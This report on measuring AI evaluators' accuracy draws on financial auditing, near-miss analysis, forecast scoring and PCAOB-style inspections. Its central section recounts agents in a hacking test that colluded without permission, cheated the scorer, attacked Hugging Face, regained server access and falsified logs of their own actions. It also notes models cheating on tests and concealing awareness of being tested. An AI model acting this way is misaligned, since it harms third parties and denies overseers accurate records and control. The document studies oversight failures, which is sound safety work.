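Like an AI evaluator's rate of visible misses, the restatement rate is a product of three quantities:

restatement rate = share of accounts with a serious error × share of errors the auditor lets through × share of those that somebody later discovers

Only the middle one describes the auditor. The invented auditors below differ widely but have the same restatement rate.

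| Auditor | Accounts with a serious error before the audit | Errors the auditor catches | Remaining errors that surface | Restatement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20% | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| South | 4% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| East | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

North is an excellent auditor with careless clients, while South is a mediocre auditor with careful ones. After their audits, 2% of each firm's clients still have seriously wrong accounts, so an investor who only wants to know whether to trust the accounts can reasonably treat the two firms alike. Doxey and colleagues answer that investor's question well. A government choosing an evaluator needs to know what share of flaws the evaluator catches, because the next model may be far more dangerous than the previous ones, and an evaluator like South would miss half of that model's flaws.

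East is the worst case for investors. A tenth of its clients have wrong accounts after the audit, but few of the errors surface, perhaps because its clients never change auditor. Ranking firms by restatements would reward East for keeping other people away from the books, and would punish a firm that admitted its own mistakes. Rajgopal and colleagues mention that managers and auditors already have incentives not to disclose errors they find.

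Researchers can still use restatements to compare auditors whose clients make errors equally often and whose misses are equally likely to surface. Under those conditions, an auditor with twice the restatement rate misses twice the share of errors. With data on tens of thousands of company-years, researchers can adjust for differences between clients and get reasonably close to these conditions. They also need to attribute each restatement to the auditor who approved the faulty accounts, who may not be the auditor at the time of the correction.

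### What a missed-flaw rate for AI would need

An equivalent measure for AI evaluators would count the flaws that others later find in models an evaluator has cleared. It has four requirements, none of which is fully in place in 2026.

An auditor's opinion covers named accounts for a named year. To be checked in the same way, an evaluator would have to state which version of a model it tested, when, with which safeguards, and what it concluded. Some evaluators already make claims that a later tester could check, such as METR's time horizon estimates. The four claims that Apollo is examining at OpenAI are also specific enough. A report that found only "no significant concerns" could hardly ever be proved wrong. Outsiders also can't score claims they never see, such as those in METR's private reports to companies.

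Companies change auditors for many reasons, so a new auditor regularly takes a second look at the books. In AI, second looks happen by chance. For example, researchers got far better hacking results from GPT-4 Turbo than the first team had, in effect correcting the earlier evaluation. The White House accord asks each company for an external auditor or evaluator, but not for another to check the first one's conclusions. The second evaluator should re-examine every cleared model or a random selection, because a search confined to suspicious cases would have the same bias as the lawsuits.

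There is no rule for what counts as a miss, because evaluators have no common standard for what a serious flaw is. Suppose an evaluator clears a model after a hacking test, and a later tester gets it to succeed by allowing ten times as many tokens. The first evaluator will say that the later test was a different one, and the second will say that any real attacker could have paid for the extra tokens. The parties need to settle before the first test whether such a result counts as a miss, and how to treat attack methods invented later. Accountants have trouble defining a miss even with written standards. In 2021 the SEC objected to an accounting treatment common among SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy a business. Ideagen counted more than 1,000 SPAC-related restatements that year, and Doxey and colleagues left SPACs out of their study because they did not consider these corrections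 audit failures.

**Models that remain available.** Old ledgers don't change, but a developer can alter or withdraw a model within weeks. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy and test it years later. For other models, only the developer can supply the exact version and the filters, tools and instructions used with it. The accord's four layers include no duty to keep these. Checking claims about how a model behaved inside a company also requires the company's logs, because a new test can't recreate what the model did at the time. Serious accounting errors in Doxey and colleagues' data went uncorrected for about a year and a half on average, so developers might have to keep all of this for at least two or three years.

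If all four were in place, AI evaluators could have a better measure than financial auditors do. When an auditor catches an error, the client usually fixes it before publication and outsiders never learn of it. An evaluator can keep a record of the flaws it reported, which makes it possible to estimate the detection rate directly:

detection rate ≤ flaws reported ÷ (flaws reported + misses found later)

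This calculation doesn't depend on the share of models that are flawed. It gives an upper limit on the detection rate because the later search will probably miss some flaws too. If an evaluator reported eight genuine flaws and the models it cleared turned out to contain two more, it detected at most 80% of the flaws in the models it evaluated.

The sample would be very small, though. Doxey and colleagues had roughly 2,600 company-years with serious errors to study. With only ten flaws, an evaluator that caught eight could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, even if a later search found all ten.

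## Can near misses and forecasts stand in for catastrophes?

A near miss is an incident that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so we can more often check whether evaluators had warned of the danger. We can also ask evaluators to give probabilities for specific events, then score those forecasts once we know what happened. Both approaches assume that an evaluator who does well on smaller events would also do well on catastrophes.

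### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious near miss so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The test used tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work on their own with access to a computer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents managed to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The people who made ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its exercises can't be solved in the required way, and agents given these exercises started looking for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

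Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

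About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. As far as METR could tell, the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which several outside evaluators had tested.

### What evaluators had said beforehand

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, came closest to describing the incident in advance. It covered AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR examined whether those agents were able and inclined to start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents operating on its own without human knowledge or approval), and whether the companies' safeguards would stop such an attempt. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially in the coming months.

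This fits the July incident fairly well. The agents organised themselves without permission, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice. The attack lost momentum on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified. But it persisted to some extent, because on 19 July agents in a separate test used material left by the earlier ones to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server. OpenAI had launched all these agents itself, though, so only their cooperation and the attack were unauthorised. The forecast in METR's report was right, but it was easy to get right, because "plausibly" would not have been proved wrong if nothing had happened all summer.

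METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, is harder to judge. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but it didn't trust either number. The cheating finding was also a hit, since the July attack grew out of cheating.

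But METR also concluded that OpenAI's detection and reporting of this kind of misbehaviour was "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run took control of an internal server on the day METR published this. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and made some fixes. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents behind the attack were communicating by the next day.

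METR's reassurance was therefore a poor prediction. It doesn't fully count as a miss, because METR was testing a model and couldn't inspect how OpenAI monitored its research computers. METR also warned that nobody could check this without deep access to a company's internal systems. But METR still offered the reassurance, so any record of its forecasts should include it.

Britain's AI Security Institute saw a smaller version of the July incident before it happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes the institute's hacking tests, in which Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples. On one impossible task, the model ran code on an external service, which set off a security alert at the institute. The July incident also started with impossible tasks and a model reaching outside its test, so the institute had seen the same kind of behaviour,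 but nothing close to the same scale. The overall cheating rate did not help predict the incident, because it was lower than GPT-5.5's 15%, which made the problem appear to be shrinking.

Apollo's assessment appeared on 9 July, a day after the agents set up their main message board. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo did not find evidence that Sol posed a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming" than the comparison models, which were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex and some pre-release versions. Sol's accuracy didn't drop when Apollo gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly. Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The system card warns that the lower rate isn't clearly good news, since Sol may have been just as suspicious but less open about it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6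 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, written before the incident became public, called the combination of frequent cheating and little sign of suspicion unnerving.

Some Sol agents took part in the attack, and one of them ran code on a Hugging Face server. That doesn't refute Apollo's verdict, which only compared Sol with earlier models, because a model can be dangerous without being much more dangerous than its predecessor. To show that the verdict was wrong, somebody would have to put GPT-5.5 in the same conditions and find that it behaved much better. Without such a test, the verdict can't be counted as right or wrong.

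No published outside evaluation covers the internal model that led the attack, which only a small number of OpenAI staff used. METR had tested OpenAI's most capable internal models in February and March, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been in training since then, while other agents were already leaving each other unauthorised notes. After the attack, METR's investigators couldn't run the model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

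### Would earlier access have helped?

Apollo Research argues that the usual outside evaluation could not have caught the incident. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had made the first point in July in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

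The argument clearly holds for the internal model, because OpenAI never planned to release it and so there would never have been a pre-release test. The argument is too strong for Sol, because the British institute's test did bring out a small version of the behaviour. Apollo also has an interest in the argument, since it now has a team working inside OpenAI.

Better access might not have been enough either. OpenAI's own staff had all the access they needed, and in May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. But the incident responders didn't understand how significant the messages were. An embedded evaluator might have understood, particularly if their only job was to look for this, but they would have needed good judgement as well as access.

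Even an expert who knew that an attack had happened could be wrong about what it was like. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated, later listed five things that she had got wrong at the start:

- She expected a few agents to have escaped separately, or one agent with several helpers, and found large teams drawn from 1,200 agents.
- She thought press reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other might be garbled, but the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on one message board alone.
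- She assumed they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, and wanted to find out how to make the scorer accept them.
- Agents often risked failing their own exercises to help the group.
- They went to great lengths to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators had contained some falsified commands, though the ones they found were small tests.

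These are recollections, and Cotra hadn't written down any probabilities beforehand. But they suggest we shouldn't expect evaluators to predict the details of an incident with no precedent. METR's claim in May held up partly because it covered a broad class of events.

### How the nuclear industry learns from near misses

Nuclear regulators use near misses more systematically. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later a very similar sequence of events at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted part of the core.

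The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. For each serious fault at a plant, analysts estimate the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core, given what had already failed. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. If its backup generators fail once in 50 attempts and its last means of cooling fails once in 20, and the two are independent, the chance of core damage was:

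1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

The commission counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Analysts can add up these chances to estimate how often to expect an accident, even if none has happened. Twenty events like the invented example, spread over 1,000 years of reactor operation, would give 0.02 expected accidents, or one every 50,000 years of operation.

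An AI version could start the same way, by listing the protections that failed and the ones that held. In July, the isolation between agents and the barrier between the test and the internet both failed, and staff didn't act on early alerts. The next step would be much harder. Nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail because they have records of many of them, but nobody has comparable figures for AI monitoring or for how staff respond to alerts. The failures in July were also far from independent, because agents that got past one barrier went on to look for a way past the next and told each other what they had found. Multiplying the separate failure rates would therefore make a catastrophe look much less likely than it was.

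The nuclear programme also rates plants and faults, not inspectors. To judge evaluators by near misses, somebody would have to compare each near miss with what evaluators had said beforehand, as we did above for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has disclosed other incidents that could be compared this way, in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluators' own hacking tests, including one at the British institute. But AI companies have a lot of discretion over which incidents to publish, so an evaluator whose clients are unusually open about their near misses could end up with the worst record.

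### How to score a forecast

A forecast that comes with a probability can be scored more precisely than a warning. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each event, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast probability and squares the result. The forecaster's score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

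Suppose there are ten events, of which two happen. A forecaster who says 20% every time is off by 0.8 twice and by 0.2 eight times:

(2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.16

If two of ten events happen, a forecaster who always says 0% gets a Brier score of 0.20, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25, where lower is better. Forecasters also score better when they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. One who gave 70% to the two events that happened and 10% to the other eight would score 0.026.

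The Brier score works much less well on rare events, as the table shows for forecasters who give the same answer every time.

| Forecast | Average score if 20% of events happen | Average score if 1 in 1,000 happens |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate | 0.16 | 0.000999 |
| Always 0% | 0.20 | 0.001000 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When events are rare, the score easily identifies a forecaster who always says 50%. But it barely separates one who knows the true risk from one who thinks catastrophes are impossible, which is the difference we care about most. If p is the share of events that happen, the better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its typical chance variation only after about 16(1 − p)/p questions. This means 64 questions when p is 20%, and about 16,000 when p is 1 in 1,000. With 100 questions about 1-in-1,000 events, there is a 90% chance that none of the events happens, and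 then the forecaster who always says 0% gets a perfect score.

One reply is to use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. This would stop forecasters from saying 0%, but they could say 1 in 10,000 instead. If the true probability was 1 in 1,000, it would still take about 2,100 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 over one who said 1 in 10,000.

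Evaluators should forecast fairly common events. For example, they could estimate the chance that another tester will find a universal jailbreak within three months, or that a company will disclose an incident of a given severity by the end of the year. They should all answer the same questions so that none of them can choose easy ones. The questions should also preferably avoid outcomes that depend on how a company reacts to the evaluator, because a good forecast of a failure looks bad if the company then prevents the failure. Asking what a second tester will find in a stored copy of the model mostly avoids this problem.

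None of the evaluators' statements before July could be scored this way, because they used words such as "plausibly" and "substantially" rather than numbers. Cotra has since written that, within six months, frontier agents will likely be capable of setting up a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. The date makes this easier to check than most such claims, but the forecast doesn't give a numerical probability, and agents may be capable of setting up such a deployment without ever doing so.

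### Predicting what a model will do after release

A model may seem safe in a small test and then do something dangerous when it handles billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability, however small, that the model will show a particular harmful behaviour. They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as they add more prompts, and extend the trend to a much larger number. Their forecasts held up across as much as a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions. The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same kind of source as the tested ones.

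OpenAI now makes forecasts from real conversations. It takes past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and uses an automatic grader to count how often the reply breaks the rules. For Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate the harassment policy. To check the method's accuracy, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 the same way and compared the results with the model's actual behaviour. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misreporting finished work. For forbidden content, the larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories, where chance matters more.

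That is quite accurate, but it checks the simulation rather than a forecast made before release. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed its method too much to compare them fairly with what happened. An evaluator that wants credit for its forecasts would have to keep its method fixed, or at least keep running the old version until the results are in.

A second set of forecasts covered coding work inside OpenAI. The simulation predicted that Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems, than GPT-5.5 would. When OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Sol, it saw increases of a similar size. Transformer puts the rate of such actions at about 1 in 400 tasks. On 9 July OpenAI also reported that it had never seen Sol's behaviour reach the most severe category, misbehaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.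 By then Sol agents were already running in the tests that led to the attack. The attack doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts were wrong, because they covered ordinary coding work. It came from hacking exercises, some of them impossible, which the models attempted with some safeguards switched off.

### Does skill on small events carry over?

Other industries have wrongly assumed that fewer minor incidents mean a lower risk of catastrophe. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found in 2007 that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents. But preventing explosions requires different work from preventing falls and cuts, which BP had been much better at.

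A little evidence suggests that AI evaluation has the same problem. Apollo reported that its simpler "precursor" evaluations, which look for the abilities a model would need in order to scheme, had limited power to predict the results of its fuller scheming tests. METR's reassurance in June also relied on OpenAI's skill at detecting minor misbehaviour carrying over to detecting something worse.

The results of Jones and colleagues are more encouraging, probably because the rare events they predicted were rarer cases of behaviour they had already measured. An evaluator who accurately predicts how often a model will help with mildly dangerous chemistry may well be good at predicting how often it will help with very dangerous chemistry. The same record would be much weaker evidence that the evaluator can detect deliberate sabotage, because a model trying to sabotage its developer would also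 try to avoid detection.

METR made a similar point about Sol. METR may become more worried if future models visibly misbehave much less, because the models may have learned to hide it. The agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer and seem to have given little thought to human investigators. METR could reconstruct the attack largely because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. Finding a model that keeps its plans out of its reasoning would take a different skill, and the July incident doesn't show which evaluators have it.

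## Do inspections of an evaluator's work predict what it misses?

An overseer can examine how an evaluator reached its conclusions even when nobody can tell whether they were right. The PCAOB, which Congress created after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, does this for US financial auditing. Its inspectors read auditors' files and report inspection findings, which are faults in how an auditor did the work, whether or not the accounts were wrong. Inspectors don't have to wait for a disaster, so a similar body could start examining AI evaluators at once. But its findings would help a government choose an evaluator only if evaluators with worse findings also miss more flaws.

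### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

Every year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, it chooses most of the audits it reviews because it thinks the accounts are unusually likely to contain a serious error, and others at random. The firms have no say in the choice. At the annually inspected firms in 2019, the PCAOB chose 71% of audits by risk, 22% at random and 7% to look at a topic of current concern, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021).

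Inspectors choose harder parts of the audit to review, such as the auditor's tests of revenue or of estimated loan losses, but don't redo the work. They read the work papers (the auditor's record of what it tested and concluded) and interview the team, which takes about a week on average. If something seems to be missing, they discuss it with the firm, look at any further documents, and send a written comment if they still see a problem. The firm can reply to the comment, and later has 30 days to dispute the draft report with the board and another 30 to ask the SEC to review the final one.

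The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the report. PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* defines these as cases in which the firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion" when it signed. Part I.B covers other rule breaches, and Part I.C covers breaches of independence. Criticisms of the firm's overall quality control go into Part II, which stays secret unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months.

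Suppose a company reports $50 million of goods in a warehouse, and the auditor accepts the figure without checking that the goods exist. That would be a Part I.A finding even if all the goods are there. Inspectors usually can't find out whether they are, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. A finding therefore doesn't show that the accounts were wrong. The accounts can also be wrong when an inspection finds nothing, since inspectors read only parts of an audit and don't try to find every fault in those parts.

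### Six years of deficiency rates

Inspections are usually summarized by the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A finding. The table combines figures from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Soyoung Ho) and *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers.

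| Year of inspection | All firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

For 2025, inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. The rate at which they found deficiencies had halved in two years. It isn't clear whether auditors improved a great deal or the PCAOB became easier to satisfy.

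The PCAOB itself changed during those two years. Canadian Accountant reports that it survived an attempt to abolish it, then lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff. The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients. He told an advisory group that this might let the PCAOB inspect more audits.

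George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that the fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate to 8% is suspicious. If the earlier improvement had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. Inspectors looked at 64 audits from each firm, and Kramer puts the odds of so large a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. The dates on the firms' inspection reports were also spread over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four reports had the same date. Kramer thinks the most likely reason is that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings its staff had proposed, but admits this is speculation. Ernst & Young's rate fell the most, from 28% to 5%. Logothetis and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work there, and Kramer asks whether they stayed out of its case.

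The rate also fell at small US firms outside the international networks, from 53% to 32%, which counts a little against the idea that the board favoured the biggest firms in particular. The rate rose slightly at the foreign members of those networks, from 24% to 26%. Logothetis says that the PCAOB is still working out what produced the results.

The same question came up while the rate was rising, when SEC commissioner Peirce (2023) asked whether part of the increase came from a change in what the PCAOB decided to report. A deficiency rate depends on both the inspector and the auditor, and an outsider who sees only the rate can't separate them. Comparing firms within one year is safer than comparing years, but inspectors choose most audits by risk, so a firm with riskier clients has harder audits inspected. Only the random selections avoid this problem. If their share was still 22% in 2025,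 each of the Big Four had about 14 of them, too few to rank the firms.

### Do findings go with wrong accounts?

The best data on this come from confidential PCAOB records, because the public reports don't identify the companies whose audits were inspected. Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher, obtained a list of inspected audits and their results for 2003 to 2012. An early draft of his study, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, covers 3,997 audits, 27% of which had a finding. It tests whether public measures, such as restatements, predict which audits had findings.

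Restatements were the best indicator of inspectors' findings among these measures. Inspectors were 11 percentage points more likely to have found fault with an audit if the company restated its accounts, and 7 points more likely if it had narrowly avoided reporting a loss, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures. Together, the public measures explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in findings.

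The draft judges the other measures against the inspectors' verdict, which it treats as accurate. To learn whether inspections predict misses, we have to ask the reverse question, which is how much an inspection finding changes the chance that a company later restates its accounts. Suppose inspectors find fault with 27% of ordinary audits and 38% of those whose accounts are later restated. A finding then multiplies the odds of a restatement by 38/27, or about 1.4. If a company had a 3% chance of restating, a finding would raise it to just over 4%, and a clean inspection would lower it to about 2.6%. This calculation is rough, but the link is clearly weak. Some of it may also arise because inspectors occasionally expose an error themselves.

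Many errors never come to light, so they never lead to a restatement. Even if two out of three serious errors stayed hidden, counting them would raise the multiplier only from 1.41 to about 1.45, provided they were like the ones that surfaced. A better explanation for the low multiplier, which the draft mentions, is that inspectors read only certain parts of an audit. If the error was in a part they skipped, they could not have found the bad work behind it.

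The published version, *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?* (Aobdia, 2019), adds the results of audit firms' internal inspections. It compares fifteen academic measures of audit quality with both kinds of inspection. Only three were significantly associated with both.

In the draft, inspectors found fault more often with audits that ended in a going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may not survive the coming year. This is surprising because researchers have usually taken such warnings as a sign of a good auditor, since clients hate them and a weak auditor would keep quiet. One explanation is that an auditor who has given a warning feels safer from lawsuits and does less work. Another is that failing companies keep such bad records that nobody can audit them properly. In either case, the inspectors saw something in the file that a reader of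 the opinion would not have guessed. An AI evaluator's report could mislead in the same way if a long list of caveats made it look careful when the evaluator had done little testing.

Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, compared each audit firm's inspection report with the quality of its clients' accounts over the period inspected. Studying whole firms rather than single audits is closer to what someone choosing an evaluator would want to know. The reports were informative for the smaller firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years. Clients of firms with serious reported deficiencies were more likely to restate their accounts, and their profits contained more abnormal accruals (gaps between profit and cash that the business doesn't explain). The evidence was weaker for firms with less serious deficiencies. The results conflicted for the large firms that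 the PCAOB inspects every year, and Zhang and Gunny conclude that those firms' reports did not distinguish good auditing from bad.

The size of the firms may explain the difference. A big firm has hundreds of audit teams, so a few dozen inspected audits reveal little about the team a particular client will get. A small firm may have only a few partners, and a partner who does one audit badly probably does the others badly too. AI evaluators are small. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI, and an inspector who read their file would have seen a good part of what Apollo does. We can therefore hope to learn more from inspecting Apollo than from inspecting Deloitte, but only whether Apollo is very bad, since inspections of small audit firms picked out only the very bad ones.

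### Is an unsupported opinion a failure if the accounts were right?

The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, has argued for years that inspection findings are a poor measure of audit quality because they rarely lead to restatements. *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?* (Teitelbaum, 2024) gives the association's figures for annually inspected US firms. Of 4,668 audits inspected between 2009 and 2022, 1,451 were deficient and 37 led to a serious restatement, so at most about one in 39 deficient audits led to one. The association's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports one restatement from 312 audits inspected in 2025. Those 312 are evidently audits by the six largest firms, since the PCAOB reviewed 780 in total.

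Teitelbaum also cites research on how clients react to inspection findings. At large firms, findings about audit procedures were followed by higher audit fees, as if clients saw the extra work as a cost of compliance. Findings that the client had misapplied accounting principles were followed by lower fees, perhaps because the auditor feared losing the client. Clients seem to care more about errors in their accounts than about gaps in the audit work.

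The PCAOB's leaders took the opposite view until 2025. In *Chair Williams Statement on Rise in Audit Deficiency Rates*, Williams (2023) said a Part I.A finding meant that an auditor had signed an opinion without finishing the work needed to verify the accounts, and called a 40% rate "completely unacceptable". Williams later gave examples of auditors who hadn't tested revenue or the cost of the company's inventory.

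Each side has something to gain. The association represents the firms that inspectors criticise, and it helps fund the directors' organisation that published Teitelbaum's article. Inspections are by far the largest part of the PCAOB's work, and the PCAOB can defend their budget more easily when inspectors find a lot wrong.

Williams has the better argument about how good the auditor is. Teitelbaum says that inspections confirm 99% of opinions, but an auditor who signed without looking would also be right most of the time. "Confirm" is also too strong a word, because after a finding the firm itself usually gathers the missing evidence and decides whether its opinion still holds. Dennis McGowan, a vice president of the association, describes going through this as an auditor. The team felt stung, gathered more evidence, and found that its opinion could stand. It may well have been right, but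 it had good reason to hope for that answer, and the inspectors couldn't check it because they had no access to the company's books.

The industry is more convincing when it says that some findings are less serious than others. Tom Quaadman of the US Chamber of Commerce told Ho that a deficiency can be as simple as a difference of opinion between the auditor and the inspector. But the law firm Gibson Dunn notes that the PCAOB has told companies' audit committees to be sceptical when an auditor blames a finding on a difference in judgement, or says "It was just a documentation problem". Auditing, unlike AI evaluation, has detailed written standards, so an inspector can often settle such a dispute by pointing to a procedure that the auditor should have carried out.

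### What an inspector could check in an AI evaluation

An evaluator's file would hold the test plan, the exact model version, the settings and tools, transcripts of what the model did, and the reasoning behind the conclusions. Three existing standards suggest what the file should contain, although they are meant to improve reporting, not for use in inspections.

- STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for how AI developers report tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It asks for details such as how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how they scored the answers, and how the results affected their judgement of the risk.
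- *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to go with every evaluation. It covers who the evaluators were, the scope, the methods, the access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.
- AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations, and its conflict-of-interest rules have attracted criticism.

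An inspector could turn these into questions about a particular file. The table uses cases from earlier in the report.

| Part of the file | Question for the inspector | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort (how hard the evaluator tried to bring out what the model can do) | Had results stopped improving when the evaluator stopped? | In the British institute's hacking test, performance was still climbing at 100 million tokens |
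| Number of runs | How high could the true rate be after this many clean runs? | No false alarms in 20 cases still allows a rate of up to 14% |
| Access obtained | Could the evaluator have seen the problem if it was there? | METR was reassured by OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour but couldn't inspect how it monitored its research computers |
| Evidence for each claim | Did anyone read the transcripts behind the score? | GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to 6 once reviewers had removed successes that came from exploiting loopholes |

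Inspectors can answer these questions before the field agrees on the best way to test a model, because they only have to check whether the evaluator's conclusion fits its evidence. If a model was still getting better at hacking when the token budget ran out, the file can't support the claim that the model is unable to carry out an attack, whatever method the evaluator used. It could support a narrower claim about what the model did within that budget. A finding that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion is the nearest equivalent to a Part I.A finding, and inspectors could start making such findings now.

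The three standards mainly cover what an evaluator should disclose and the conditions it should work under. An evaluator that ran each test only once, with a tiny budget, could fully satisfy a disclosure rule by reporting this. An AI inspector would also need to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, as the PCAOB does.

Inspectors of AI evaluators would have one advantage over the PCAOB, because an evaluator's transcripts record what the model did. An auditor's work papers rarely contain the client's error, which is in books that the inspector can't see. If a model tried to disable a monitor in run 312 and nobody noticed, an inspector who reads that run has found a miss without waiting for a catastrophe or inferring it from the quality of the paperwork. An evaluation can produce far more transcripts than anyone could read, so inspectors would have to read a random sample and search the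 rest by computer. They also couldn't trust every record, because agents can falsify their own, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face.

### Would inspectors reward paperwork?

The main worry about inspecting evaluators is that they would learn to produce good files rather than find more flaws. Evidence from auditing suggests that this danger is real, but that inspections also detect more than bad paperwork. Aobdia found a connection between PCAOB findings and restatements, which should not exist if the findings were only about paperwork. The connection is weak, though, so firms could still improve their files a lot without improving their auditing. Nobody can say how much of the fall in 2025 came from better files alone.

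The danger is greater in AI because an evaluator's file can't contain behaviour that its tests never brought out. The first team that tested GPT-4 Turbo on software vulnerabilities, for example, missed most of what the model could do. Even if the team had logged every run, read every transcript and disclosed every setting, an inspector would have found no sign of the missing ability, because the model never showed it in any of the runs. Inspectors can find behaviour that an evaluator recorded and overlooked, but to catch a gap like this one they would have to know enough about testing to see that the evaluator should have tried something else.

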